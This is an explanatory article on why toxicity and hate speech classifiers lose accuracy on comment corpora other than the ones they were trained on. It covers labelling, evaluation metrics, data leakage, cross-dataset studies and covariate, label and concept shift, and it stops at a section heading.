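# Why toxicity models fail on specialised comment corpora: distribution shift and small training sets

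## What is a toxicity model, and how is it tested?

A toxicity model is a program that gives a written comment a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that are more likely to be abusive. News sites and platforms use these models to hold comments back, to sort the queue for human moderators, or to warn people as they type. Researchers use them to estimate how much abuse a forum contains. The model is a classifier that an algorithm fits to thousands of comments people have already marked as toxic or not, so nobody writes its rules by hand. It can then score comments that nobody has marked. These models often do well on new comments from the collection they were fitted to, but much worse on comments from another site, community or year.

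The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective API model. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Hate speech is narrower. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reserves the term for language that attacks people, or promotes hate towards them, because of an actual or perceived identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. A sneer at someone's spelling can therefore be toxic without being hate speech. The two are often confused because researchers often train a model on one and test it on the other.

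### From a comment to a decision

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a pipeline for comments that Wikipedia editors write to each other, such as "You obviously can't read. Leave this article alone." Most later projects follow roughly the same steps.

"Ex Machina: Personal Attacks Seen at Scale" started with 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. That was too many to label, so the study drew a random sample of 37,611. Only 0.9% of these were personal attacks, which gives a classifier very little to learn from. The study therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The combined set has 115,737 comments, of which 11.7% are attacks, about thirteen times the share in the random sample. Adding these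 comments was deliberate and sensible, but it means that attacks are far more common in the corpus than on Wikipedia itself.

At least ten paid crowd workers, who had first passed a ten-question test, then labelled each comment by whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. If seven of ten workers answer yes for the comment above, its label under a majority vote is "attack", and the three dissenting answers are discarded. Workers often disagreed, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is in line with other crowdsourced studies of online abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried training on the fraction of workers who answered yes, 0.7 in this example, instead of the majority label. For every design they tried, this produced a better classifier, even at predicting the majority vote. Most projects have still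 used the majority vote.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained fairly simple models on counts of words or of short character sequences. Later work has mostly started from a pretrained language model, and Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, a review of 140 publications, describe BERT as the state-of-the-art choice. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built it at Google in two stages:

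- In pretraining, the network processes about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The training procedure hides 15% of the words or word pieces and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. (A side task is to tell whether one sentence really followed another.)
- In fine-tuning, researchers add one small output layer and continue training on labelled examples, adjusting every parameter, old and new.

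The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and condenses a comment into 768 numbers. To classify the comment as toxic or not toxic, the added layer uses 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to turn those numbers into two probabilities that sum to 1. The probability for "toxic" is the score. Only the 1,536 new weights start untrained, so fine-tuning can work with far less text than pretraining.

If the comment scores 0.64, the meaning of that number depends on the training labels. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that a model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack, while a model trained on vote fractions estimates the share of annotators who would; neither estimate measures how nasty the comment is.

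To act on the score, someone has to pick a threshold. The site would hold the comment back at a threshold of 0.5 but publish it at 0.7, so a different threshold changes the decisions without changing the model. Papers using Perspective have often set the threshold at 0.7, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes such choices as ad hoc and often unreported.

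### Three splits and one assumption

Researchers shuffle their labelled comments and split them into a training set, a validation set (often called the development set) and a test set. Wulczyn and colleagues used a 3:1:1 ratio, or roughly 69,000, 23,000 and 23,000 comments.

The training set is what the algorithm fits the parameters to. The validation set is for decisions that fitting cannot settle:

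- **When to stop.** Training passes over the same comments several times. After a while the model goes on improving on those comments by memorising their quirks, and gets worse on others. Researchers therefore check the validation score after each pass and keep the version that scored highest, which is known as early stopping.
- **Which model to keep.** Wulczyn and colleagues compared eight designs with 15 random settings each, so 120 runs, on the development set. Devlin and colleagues used theirs to choose among four learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters). They also found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set.
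- **Where to put the threshold.** One can try every candidate value on the validation comments and keep whichever gives the preferred balance of errors.

The test set stays untouched until the end. This third set is necessary because the best validation score from 120 runs is partly due to luck and is therefore too high. In practice people break this rule, sometimes without noticing. Yin and Zubiaga describe a re-examination of two hate speech models that had been considered state of the art. One used features extracted from the training and test sets together. The other used data in which examples of the rarer class had been duplicated before the split, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both sets. Both mistakes raise the test score without improving the model.

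Even a clean split relies on the assumption, stated by Yin and Zubiaga, that the training data, the test data and all future cases come from the same distribution. Shuffling makes this true of the training, validation and test sets, but it doesn't ensure the same for next year's comments or another site's. A stopping point and threshold chosen on the validation set may therefore be wrong for those comments. Tests on held-out comments from the training corpus are called in-domain, and tests on a different corpus are called out-of-domain. A distribution shift is any relevant difference between the training data and the data a model is later used or tested on, whether in the comments, the share that are toxic or what counts as toxic.

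### The corpora that keep coming back

In practice the pool is usually one of a few public datasets. Shahi and Majchrzak find that Twitter has been the main source, largely because its data used to be easy to get. Six corpora recur in the research on toxicity models:

- **Wikipedia talk pages**, often just "the Jigsaw data": about 160,000 comments, which Jigsaw had some 5,000 crowd workers rate for toxicity and subtypes such as threats and insults, and then used for a public contest on the Kaggle platform. (The personal-attack corpus above is a sibling from the same pages.)
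- **Civil Comments**: 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% are toxic. About 450,000 also carry labels for the identities they mention.
- **Waseem and Hovy**: 16,914 tweets. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, found them by searching for slurs and contentious terms, and labelled 20% sexist, 12% racist and the rest neither.
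- **Davidson**: 24,802 tweets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sampled tweets with words from a hate speech lexicon. Crowd workers called 5% hate speech, 76% merely offensive and about 17% neither.
- **Founta**: 80,000 tweets, most of them a random sample and an eighth picked as likely to be abusive. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected five judgments on each, with a choice of abusive, hateful, spam or normal.
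- **HatEval**: 19,600 English and Spanish tweets about immigrants and women, from a contest that Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, organised. They over-represented hateful tweets on purpose, and 42% of the English test set is hateful.

The datasets differ in both their labels and their proportions of toxic or offensive comments. About one comment in twelve is toxic in Civil Comments, while four in five of Davidson's tweets are at least offensive. Because of this difference, the choice of metric matters when testing a model.

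### Precision, recall and the rest

Take an invented test set of 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and a model with a fixed threshold:

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Not toxic (900) | 30 | 870 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 60 of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

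Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, weighted equally. For the non-toxic comments, precision is 870 of 910 (0.96), recall is 870 of 900 (0.97) and F1 is 0.96. Averaging this with the F1 of 0.63 for the toxic comments gives a macro-F1 of about 0.80.

Accuracy, the share of comments a model classifies correctly, can make a useless model look good. The model above is right on 930 of 1,000 comments, an accuracy of 93%. A model that never flags anything is right on 900, an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 is 0.47. Basile and colleagues ranked the HatEval entries by macro-F1 for this reason, because they wanted a measure that did not depend on the size of the classes.

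Macro-F1 can still hide a weak class, and other averages hide more. In the example, macro-F1 is 0.80, but F1 on toxic comments is only 0.63. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best model, but its precision on the hate speech class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. When a paper gives a single F1, the first thing to check is which kind it is.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. The other two common metrics depend only on the order in which the model ranks the comments. Borkan and colleagues describe ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. Suppose a model scores five comments whose labels, from the highest score to the lowest, are not toxic, toxic, toxic, not toxic, not toxic. The toxic comment ranks higher in four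 of the six possible pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, so the ROC AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. It is the mean of the precision at each toxic comment, counting from the top of the same list. Precision is 1/2 at the first toxic comment and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.58.

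ROC AUC and average precision have different chance levels. Ranking comments at random gives a ROC AUC of 0.5 whatever the data, but an average precision equal to the prevalence, the share of comments that are toxic. In a large test set where one comment in ten is toxic, that is 0.10. The same model can therefore look excellent on ROC AUC and poor on average precision. One example in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis models, has a ROC AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

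McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common advice to prefer average precision when the positive class is rare. They argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better for rare classes and can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. It seems safest to report both AUROC and average precision, along with the prevalence. Neither metric reveals a bad threshold. If every score on a new site came out 0.2 higher, both metrics would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag far more comments.

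### The Perspective API

In many published tests, the researchers sent their comments to Perspective, a service Jigsaw launched in 2017, and trained no model themselves. A website or a researcher's script submits a text and receives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as insult and threat. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and they attribute its spread partly to the fact that it was free, fast and easy to use. It covered 18 languages, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and ran inside the comment systems of the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb.

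*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw built for the service. Jigsaw fine-tuned it on 38 million comments, mostly English, from the service's own traffic, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The model takes in raw bytes and has no fixed vocabulary, to help it cope with misspellings, emojis and deliberately disguised words.

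According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its model's scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such comments on a real site are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data from Jigsaw's Kaggle contests, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Later researchers can compare new models with Perspective on those texts,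 but not on any corpus that nobody scored before the closure.

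## How much do models lose on a dataset they were not trained on?

Published losses range from about 2 points of macro-F1 to more than 70, where a point is 0.01. The loss depends heavily on the combination of training and test datasets and, in recent studies, also on the pretrained model behind the classifier.

In a cross-dataset evaluation, researchers train a model on one published dataset and test it on another, after merging the second dataset's labels into two classes (abusive and not abusive). They can measure the loss against the model's score on held-out data from the first dataset, or against the score of a similar model trained on the second dataset, and the two results can differ a lot. The second comparison is more relevant to a site because it estimates how much the site would gain by labelling its own comments.

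### Early tests

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt published hate speech models and tested them on each other's datasets. They used the Wikipedia personal-attack corpus and three sets of tweets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's (counting merely offensive tweets as not hateful), and 2,435 tweets collected to study hate against refugees and Muslims. Some of the models were simple ones that used short character sequences, and others were neural networks that processed words. Macro-F1 was between 0.70 and 0.86 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and between 0.11 and 0.51 when they came from different ones.

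Scores fell by more than 30 points in six of the eight tests that trained a model on one Twitter dataset and tested it on another, and by about 20 points in the other two. For example, a network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.83 on that dataset, but 0.44 on the refugee tweets and 0.28 on Davidson's.

The lowest scores, 0.11 to 0.14, came from three networks trained on tweets and tested on Wikipedia comments. About 12% of the comments in that corpus are attacks, so a model that flags every comment would score roughly 0.10. These networks must therefore have flagged the great majority of ordinary comments. Length may have contributed, since the Wikipedia comments average 84 words and the tweets 20, but Gröndahl and colleagues did not test that.

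They retrained four architectures on each dataset in turn to test whether a better design would help. Within any one dataset, the best and worst architectures were at most 7 points apart. Changing the training set made a much larger difference. One network scored 0.87 on Wikipedia comments after training on them, but 0.11 after training on Davidson's tweets.

A model can also score well on a new dataset by accident. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five models on the Davidson tweets that are offensive but not hateful, and four of them classified most of the tweets as hateful. The fifth, trained on the refugee tweets, correctly classified 89% as not hateful. But its vocabulary was so small that it lacked, on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet, and the model had learned to associate unknown words with harmless tweets.

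In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) trained a linear classifier on word counts for each of nine English datasets, including comments from a newspaper site and from Fox News. Scores often fell by more than half when a classifier was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. They report F1 for the abusive class alone, so their scores are not comparable with macro-F1.

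In Karan and Šnajder's most striking result, a classifier trained on 730 newspaper comments scored 0.816 on other comments from the same set, while one trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments scored 0.054 on them. The Wikipedia classifier caught about 3% of the toxic comments if its few flags were all correct. They conclude that a little in-domain data is better than a lot of data from elsewhere.

That's true here, but 0.816 is only slightly better than the score of around 0.77 that a rule flagging everything would get, because about 63% of the newspaper comments count as toxic (one annotator giving a rating above the lowest was enough). The classifier may have learned little more from the 730 local comments than that most comments in this set are toxic. It learned from the Wikipedia comments, of which 10% are toxic, that most comments are not.

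### Borrowing from another dataset

Karan and Šnajder also tried to get some use out of the foreign data, with a method that Hal Daumé III published in 2007 called frustratingly easy domain adaptation, or FEDA. It needs labelled comments from both datasets and works by copying features. If *x* is the list of word counts for a comment, FEDA replaces it with a list three times as long:

- (*x*, *x*, 0) for a comment from the original dataset, the one we care about
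- (*x*, 0, *x*) for a comment from the added dataset

The first block is shared, and each other block belongs to one dataset. An ordinary linear classifier learns a weight for every entry. It scores an original comment as (*w*<sub>shared</sub> + *w*<sub>original</sub>) · *x* and an added comment as (*w*<sub>shared</sub> + *w*<sub>added</sub>) · *x*. "Moron" is abusive almost everywhere, so it gets a large shared weight. "Fruit" is usually harmless but in some communities is a slur for a gay person, so its weight should end up in the block for the dataset where people use it as a slur.

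For six of the nine datasets, at least one added dataset gave a statistically significant gain, though most gains were small. The largest was 5 points, from 0.680 to 0.730, when Karan and Šnajder added posts labelled for aggression to a set of about 6,900 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. For the 730 newspaper comments, adding any of the other eight datasets lowered the score by 4 to 21 points. Karan and Šnajder suspect that the set's small size or its high share of toxic comments is the cause. The second explanation fits the results, because the aggression dataset did the least harm and its share of positive posts, 57%, is the closest to the newspaper set's 63%.

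### Scores that were too high to begin with

A drop also looks larger if the in-domain score is inflated. Two neural models for the Waseem and Hovy tweets had published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete reproduced both scores in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, then fixed the two leaks from test to training data mentioned earlier.

In the 2017 model by Badjatiya and colleagues, a neural network first learns a vector for each word from the labelled tweets, and decision trees then classify each tweet from the average of its word vectors. The published evaluation split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn, but it applied this split only to the trees. The network had already trained on every tweet and its label, so the word vectors for a test tweet partly reflected that tweet's own label. When Arango and colleagues learned the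 vectors from the training tweets alone and changed nothing else, the macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73, and the F1 on the sexist class fell from 0.89 to 0.61.

The code for Agrawal and Awekar's 2018 model had the simpler flaw of making three copies of each hateful tweet before the split. With an 85:15 split, the chance that a hateful tweet in the test set has an identical copy in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, so a program that only memorised tweets would catch nearly all of them. Arango and colleagues understate the leak at 38%, which is the chance that a given hateful tweet lands in both sets, counting the many that never reach the test set. Copying the tweets after the split lowered the macro-F1 from 0.945 to 0.796.

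Those are the corrected in-domain scores. On the HatEval tweets, both models scored about 0.47 and found only one in eight of the hateful tweets.

Arango and colleagues then asked why models that still scored 0.73 and 0.80 on the dataset they were trained on did so badly on other tweets. They downloaded the 14,949 Waseem and Hovy tweets that were still online in late 2018 and checked who wrote them. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One had posted 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other 96% of the racist tweets. A classifier can do very well on such data by learning how two people write. Arango and colleagues calculate that recognising those two accounts alone would give a macro-F1 of 0.87.

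To test this, they split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 dropped to 0.44 for one model and 0.35 for the other, even though the tweets came from the same dataset and had the same labels. The second model found 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

Their remedy was to keep at most 250 tweets per user in each class and to add hateful tweets by other people from Davidson's dataset. This left 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. Trained on these, the models scored 0.52 and 0.54 on HatEval, up from 0.47, and the F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 and 0.62. Arango and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which seems overstated because the models now flagged most of the harmless tweets as well. Since 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.59 for that class. One model did slightly better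 than that and the other did worse. The evidence for the remedy is much weaker than the evidence for the finding about authors.

BERT had already replaced these models when the extended version appeared in 2021. But Waseem and Hovy's tweets are still used as a benchmark, and when a model scores very high on them, it is still necessary to check who wrote the test tweets.

### BERT, and the pairs that transfer well

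Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran the same kind of test with BERT. They fine-tuned it on each of four Twitter datasets: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not for a 2019 contest. These are the macro-F1 scores, with in-domain results in bold:

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
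|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

Each column shows the scores on one test set, and the bold score belongs to the model trained on that dataset. The other models score 2 to 41 points lower. (Yin and Zubiaga, who reviewed these studies, give a range of 2 to 30.) Comparing a model's score on another dataset with its score on its own can show a gain instead of a loss. The OLID model scores 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta, a gain of 14 points, though it is still 2 points behind the model trained on Founta. Founta's tweets are apparently easier to classify.

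BERT models still lose performance on datasets they were not trained on, but for some pairs of datasets the loss is small. Between Founta and OLID, it is 2 points in one direction and 3 in the other. Swamy and colleagues suggest that these two datasets contain a lot of similar material. They got about 6,600 hits when they searched the Founta tweets for the terms used to collect OLID. The model trained on Davidson also does nearly as well on Founta as the model trained on Founta itself.

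Waseem and Hovy's dataset differs from the others because nearly all the abuse left in it is sexist. When Swamy and colleagues downloaded it, 11,112 of the 16,914 tweets were still available, and only 17 of those were racist. A model trained on this dataset is unlikely to learn to recognise other kinds of abuse.

Yin and Zubiaga find that models transfer better when the label is general, such as "toxic", "offensive" or "abusive", than when it is a specific kind of hate speech. They attribute this to disagreement over what counts as hate speech. General abuse also tends to contain recognisable swear words. FEDA gives "moron" a shared weight for the same reason.

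Other explanations for good transfer are shakier. Swamy and colleagues argue that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts generalise better, because the Davidson model (77% abusive) did best on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They cite Karan and Šnajder, whose newspaper and aggression datasets both have more than half positive examples and produced classifiers that did well on other datasets. But part of that result comes from the metric, the F1 of the abusive class, which is higher for a classifier that flags nearly everything than for one that misses the abuse. The newspaper classifier had learned to flag nearly everything. It scored 0.251, 0.233, 0.204 and 0.178 on the four Wikipedia datasets, where flagging every comment would score about 0.255, 0.236, 0.206 and 0.183.

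Swamy and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they used macro-F1, which penalises indiscriminate flagging. But Yin and Zubiaga point to contrary evidence from Wiegand and colleagues, who found that the two datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred best and attributed this to less biased sampling. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko offer a reason for the disagreement: changing the share of abusive posts reduces one kind of error, missed abuse or false alarms, but increases the other, and an overall F1 score can hide this.

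### A good in-domain score is necessary but not enough

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) made the largest attempt to sort out these factors in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...?* They trained 1,698 classifiers on nine public English datasets, using BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, a linear classifier and fastText (a fast, shallow model that averages word vectors). With that many results, they could examine which properties of the model and the data are associated with good scores on other datasets.

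The in-domain score was among the most important factors in how well a model did on another dataset, together with the choice of model and the type of abuse. A model that cannot tell abusive from harmless comments in its own dataset has learned nothing useful for another one, so a site that starts from a public dataset should drop any model that scores poorly on that dataset.

A high score on the training dataset does not guarantee a high score on another. Arango and colleagues' models scored 0.73 and 0.80 on the dataset they were trained on, after correction, but about 0.47 on HatEval. A model can score well on its own dataset by recognising two authors, which does not help it classify anyone else's comments.

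Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT and ALBERT tended to generalise best in Fortuna and colleagues' tests, though fastText beat BERT on some pairs of datasets. Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm that the share of abusive posts matters, and the amount of training data seemed to matter little once they took the other factors into account. Yin and Zubiaga advise caution in ranking models by how well they generalise, because few studies compare several models on the same datasets.

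### Newer models lose less, on some datasets

Most recent work starts from much larger pretrained models. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, studied implicit hate, which people express through sarcasm, stereotypes or code words without slurs. This should be hard to detect because a model cannot rely on swear words. They fine-tuned general-purpose embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion parameters.

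Their four datasets come from very different sources. IHC contains tweets from accounts of US extremist groups, and SBIC contains posts from Reddit and Twitter. People wrote the entries in DynaHate, many of which were meant to fool a classifier. A language model generated the statements in ToxiGen. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over five runs for the models that Cheremetiev and colleagues trained themselves. The models in every row but the last were trained on IHC. LAHN is an earlier method, here built on RoBERTa, a BERT variant.

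| Model | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| NV-Embed | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| NV-Embed, trained on the column's own dataset | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

NV-Embed loses 10 points on SBIC, 18 on DynaHate and only 2 on ToxiGen, compared with training on those datasets. It scores within a point of LAHN on IHC, so the two would look equal if tested only in-domain, but it is 13 to 23 points ahead on the other datasets.

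Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two models built to generate text, are slightly larger than NV-Embed and did much worse on the new datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned them as classifiers in much the same way. They suggest that such models are not designed for classification, and that safety training affects how they handle hateful text. NV-Embed is also based on a text generator, Mistral 7B, but its developers then trained it to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. That extra training may be what helps, though the study didn't test its effect separately. Among the embedding models, the larger ones did better on new datasets.

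DynaHate kept the examples that a RoBERTa classifier got wrong, so a score of 0.50 for a method built on RoBERTa is not too surprising. This selection may also explain some of the gap between LAHN and NV-Embed on DynaHate.

The choice of training set still matters a lot. E5, the smallest of the embedding models at 560 million parameters, scored 0.59 on IHC after training on SBIC, against 0.80 after training on IHC itself. This 21-point loss is about the same as BERT's in 2019. NV-Embed's advantage could also be inflated if its pretraining data included some of the test texts. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the four test datasets in the embedding models' documentation, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

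The near-perfect cross-dataset scores in *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) are weak evidence that models can handle new datasets. The researchers tested two open language models, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, on nine hate speech datasets and report cross-dataset F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00. But they had fine-tuned some of the models on 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, so those models had already seen data from the dataset they were tested on. The in-domain tests covered whole datasets, including the 2,000 comments that the classifier had trained on. For each target dataset, they list only the best source dataset. They also suspect that three of the test sets were in the models' pretraining data, because the scores were so high. Arango and colleagues found a similar leak, but when the leak is in the pretraining data, only the model's developer can fix the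 split.

### What a table of drops can show about causes

A cross-dataset table is good evidence that an in-domain score overestimates performance elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about why. When a model moves from one dataset to another, the vocabulary, the topics, the share of abusive comments and the annotators' idea of abuse all change. The model has usually also been trained on a different amount of data than the local model. One F1 score reflects all of these differences at once, so the tables are compatible with three published explanations. Karan and Šnajder say that they observe the joint effect of the type of abuse and the size of the dataset. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest a lack of shared words or differences between kinds of hate speech. Yuan and Rizoiu (2025), in *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning*, blame differing definitions and labelling criteria.

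How well a model transfers depends on more than how similar the two datasets are. In Swamy and colleagues' results, the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets is 41 points behind the local model on Davidson's, but the Davidson model is only 18 points behind on Waseem and Hovy's. Similarity is the same in both directions, so something about the training set itself must also matter, such as how narrow it is or how much abuse it contains.

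These studies also carried their thresholds over from the training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the networks that flagged nearly all Wikipedia comments in 2018 still gave the real attacks the highest scores, a higher threshold would have recovered much of the lost performance without retraining. If they ranked the comments at random, no threshold would have helped. A macro-F1 of 0.11 is consistent with both cases, but reporting ROC AUC as well would distinguish them.

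Retraining on the target dataset doesn't settle the cause either, because it supplies the right vocabulary, share of abuse and definition of abuse all at once. Gröndahl and colleagues' models recovered after retraining, which shows that they could learn the new dataset, but not which of these differences had caused the loss.

*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* comes close to isolating the effect of topic. Its 100,000 English tweets cover religion, gender, racism, politics and sports, and one team collected and labelled them all in the same way. Models trained on one topic kept on average 96% of the performance of a model trained on the target topic. In Swamy and colleagues' table, the twelve transfers between datasets kept about 80% on average, and the worst kept 57%. The two studies used different models and metrics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests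 that a change of topic reduces performance fairly little and that more of the loss comes from how each team collected and labelled its tweets.

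## How does a training corpus come to differ from the comments it is used on?

The people who build a corpus decide which comments to collect, what counts as toxic and who labels them. Two teams rarely make the same choices, and the operators of a site that later uses the model usually had no part in them.

To see what each decision changes, treat a corpus as a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y). Here x is the text of a comment and y is its label, 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The distribution gives the chance of drawing that text with that label, and it factors in two ways:

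P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common the comment is. P(y = 1 | x) is the chance that an annotator who reads it will call it toxic. P(y = 1) is the prevalence, and P(x | y) describes what toxic comments, or harmless ones, tend to look like. Call the training corpus the source and the comments the model has to judge the target. The two can differ in any of these factors:

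- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A model trained on Wikipedia talk pages moves to a chess site and meets "Hung your queen again, you patzer." A patzer is a bad chess player. Wikipedia's annotators would also call this an insult once someone explained the word, but it probably never came up in their comments.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. "Shut up, you moron" is toxic on both sites, but one comment in ten is like that on the first and one in two hundred on the second.
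- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. Annotators for a philosophy forum see nothing wrong with "That's a stupid argument." Annotators for a support group for new parents mark the same words as toxic.

Most moves from one site to another involve all three kinds of shift, and they are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Label shift also changes P(y | x) for ambiguous comments. "Nice one, genius" is more likely to be sarcasm on a site where abuse is common, even if both sites judge comments by the same standards. Missing context looks just like concept shift in the data, because x contains only the words. If the two chess players are old friends, "patzer" is a joke, but the model cannot tell that from the text.

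More source data can help with covariate shift if the new comments resemble the target ones, but it cannot fix concept shift. Suppose 80% of the source annotators would call "That's a stupid argument" toxic, but only 10% of the target site's annotators would. A classifier that fits the source labels well gives the comment a score near 0.8. Increasing the number of source-labelled copies of the comment from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that estimate from 0.04 to 0.004, but the estimate stays near 0.8 instead of moving towards the target site's 0.1.

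Adding a few local labels to the source data doesn't help much either. With 100 target labels and 100 source labels, the pooled estimate is (80 + 10) / 200 = 0.45. With 900 source labels it is 0.73, and with 9,900 it is 0.79, so adding source data moves the estimate further from the correct target value of 0.1. The model needs local labels and a way to weight them separately, which the dataset-specific blocks in FEDA provide.

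### Searching for abuse

Abuse is rare on most platforms. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. If 1% are abusive, a team would have to label about 100,000 random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Nearly all teams therefore search for abuse by keyword, by user or both. The HatEval organisers, for example, monitored likely victims and the accounts of known haters, and searched for neutral words, slurs and polarised hashtags.

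A keyword filter selects on x alone, so in principle it leaves P(y | x) unchanged and causes only covariate shift, with a higher prevalence as a by-product. But a comment without a listed word can never enter the corpus. Selecting by user can also change P(y | x), because the author isn't part of x. The same ambiguous sentence is more likely to be an attack if it comes from someone Wikipedia blocked for attacks.

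*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) measured how much hate speech keyword filters miss. Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each of five earlier datasets, ran them on a random sample of tweets, and pooled every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold. Crowd workers labelled 4,999 tweets from this pool and judged about 14% hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from two standard lists of slurs and swear words, 14.6 contained none. That ratio is 10.4 in Founta's dataset and necessarily zero in any corpus collected with those lists. The true ratio on Twitter may well be higher than 14.6, because the models had learned to recognise hate mostly from keyword-based data.

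Hate without the listed words was also harder to detect. BERT, trained on part of the new dataset, found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed word and 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a reliable estimate, but the other two models that Rahman and colleagues tested did worse on them.

### When "football" predicts abuse

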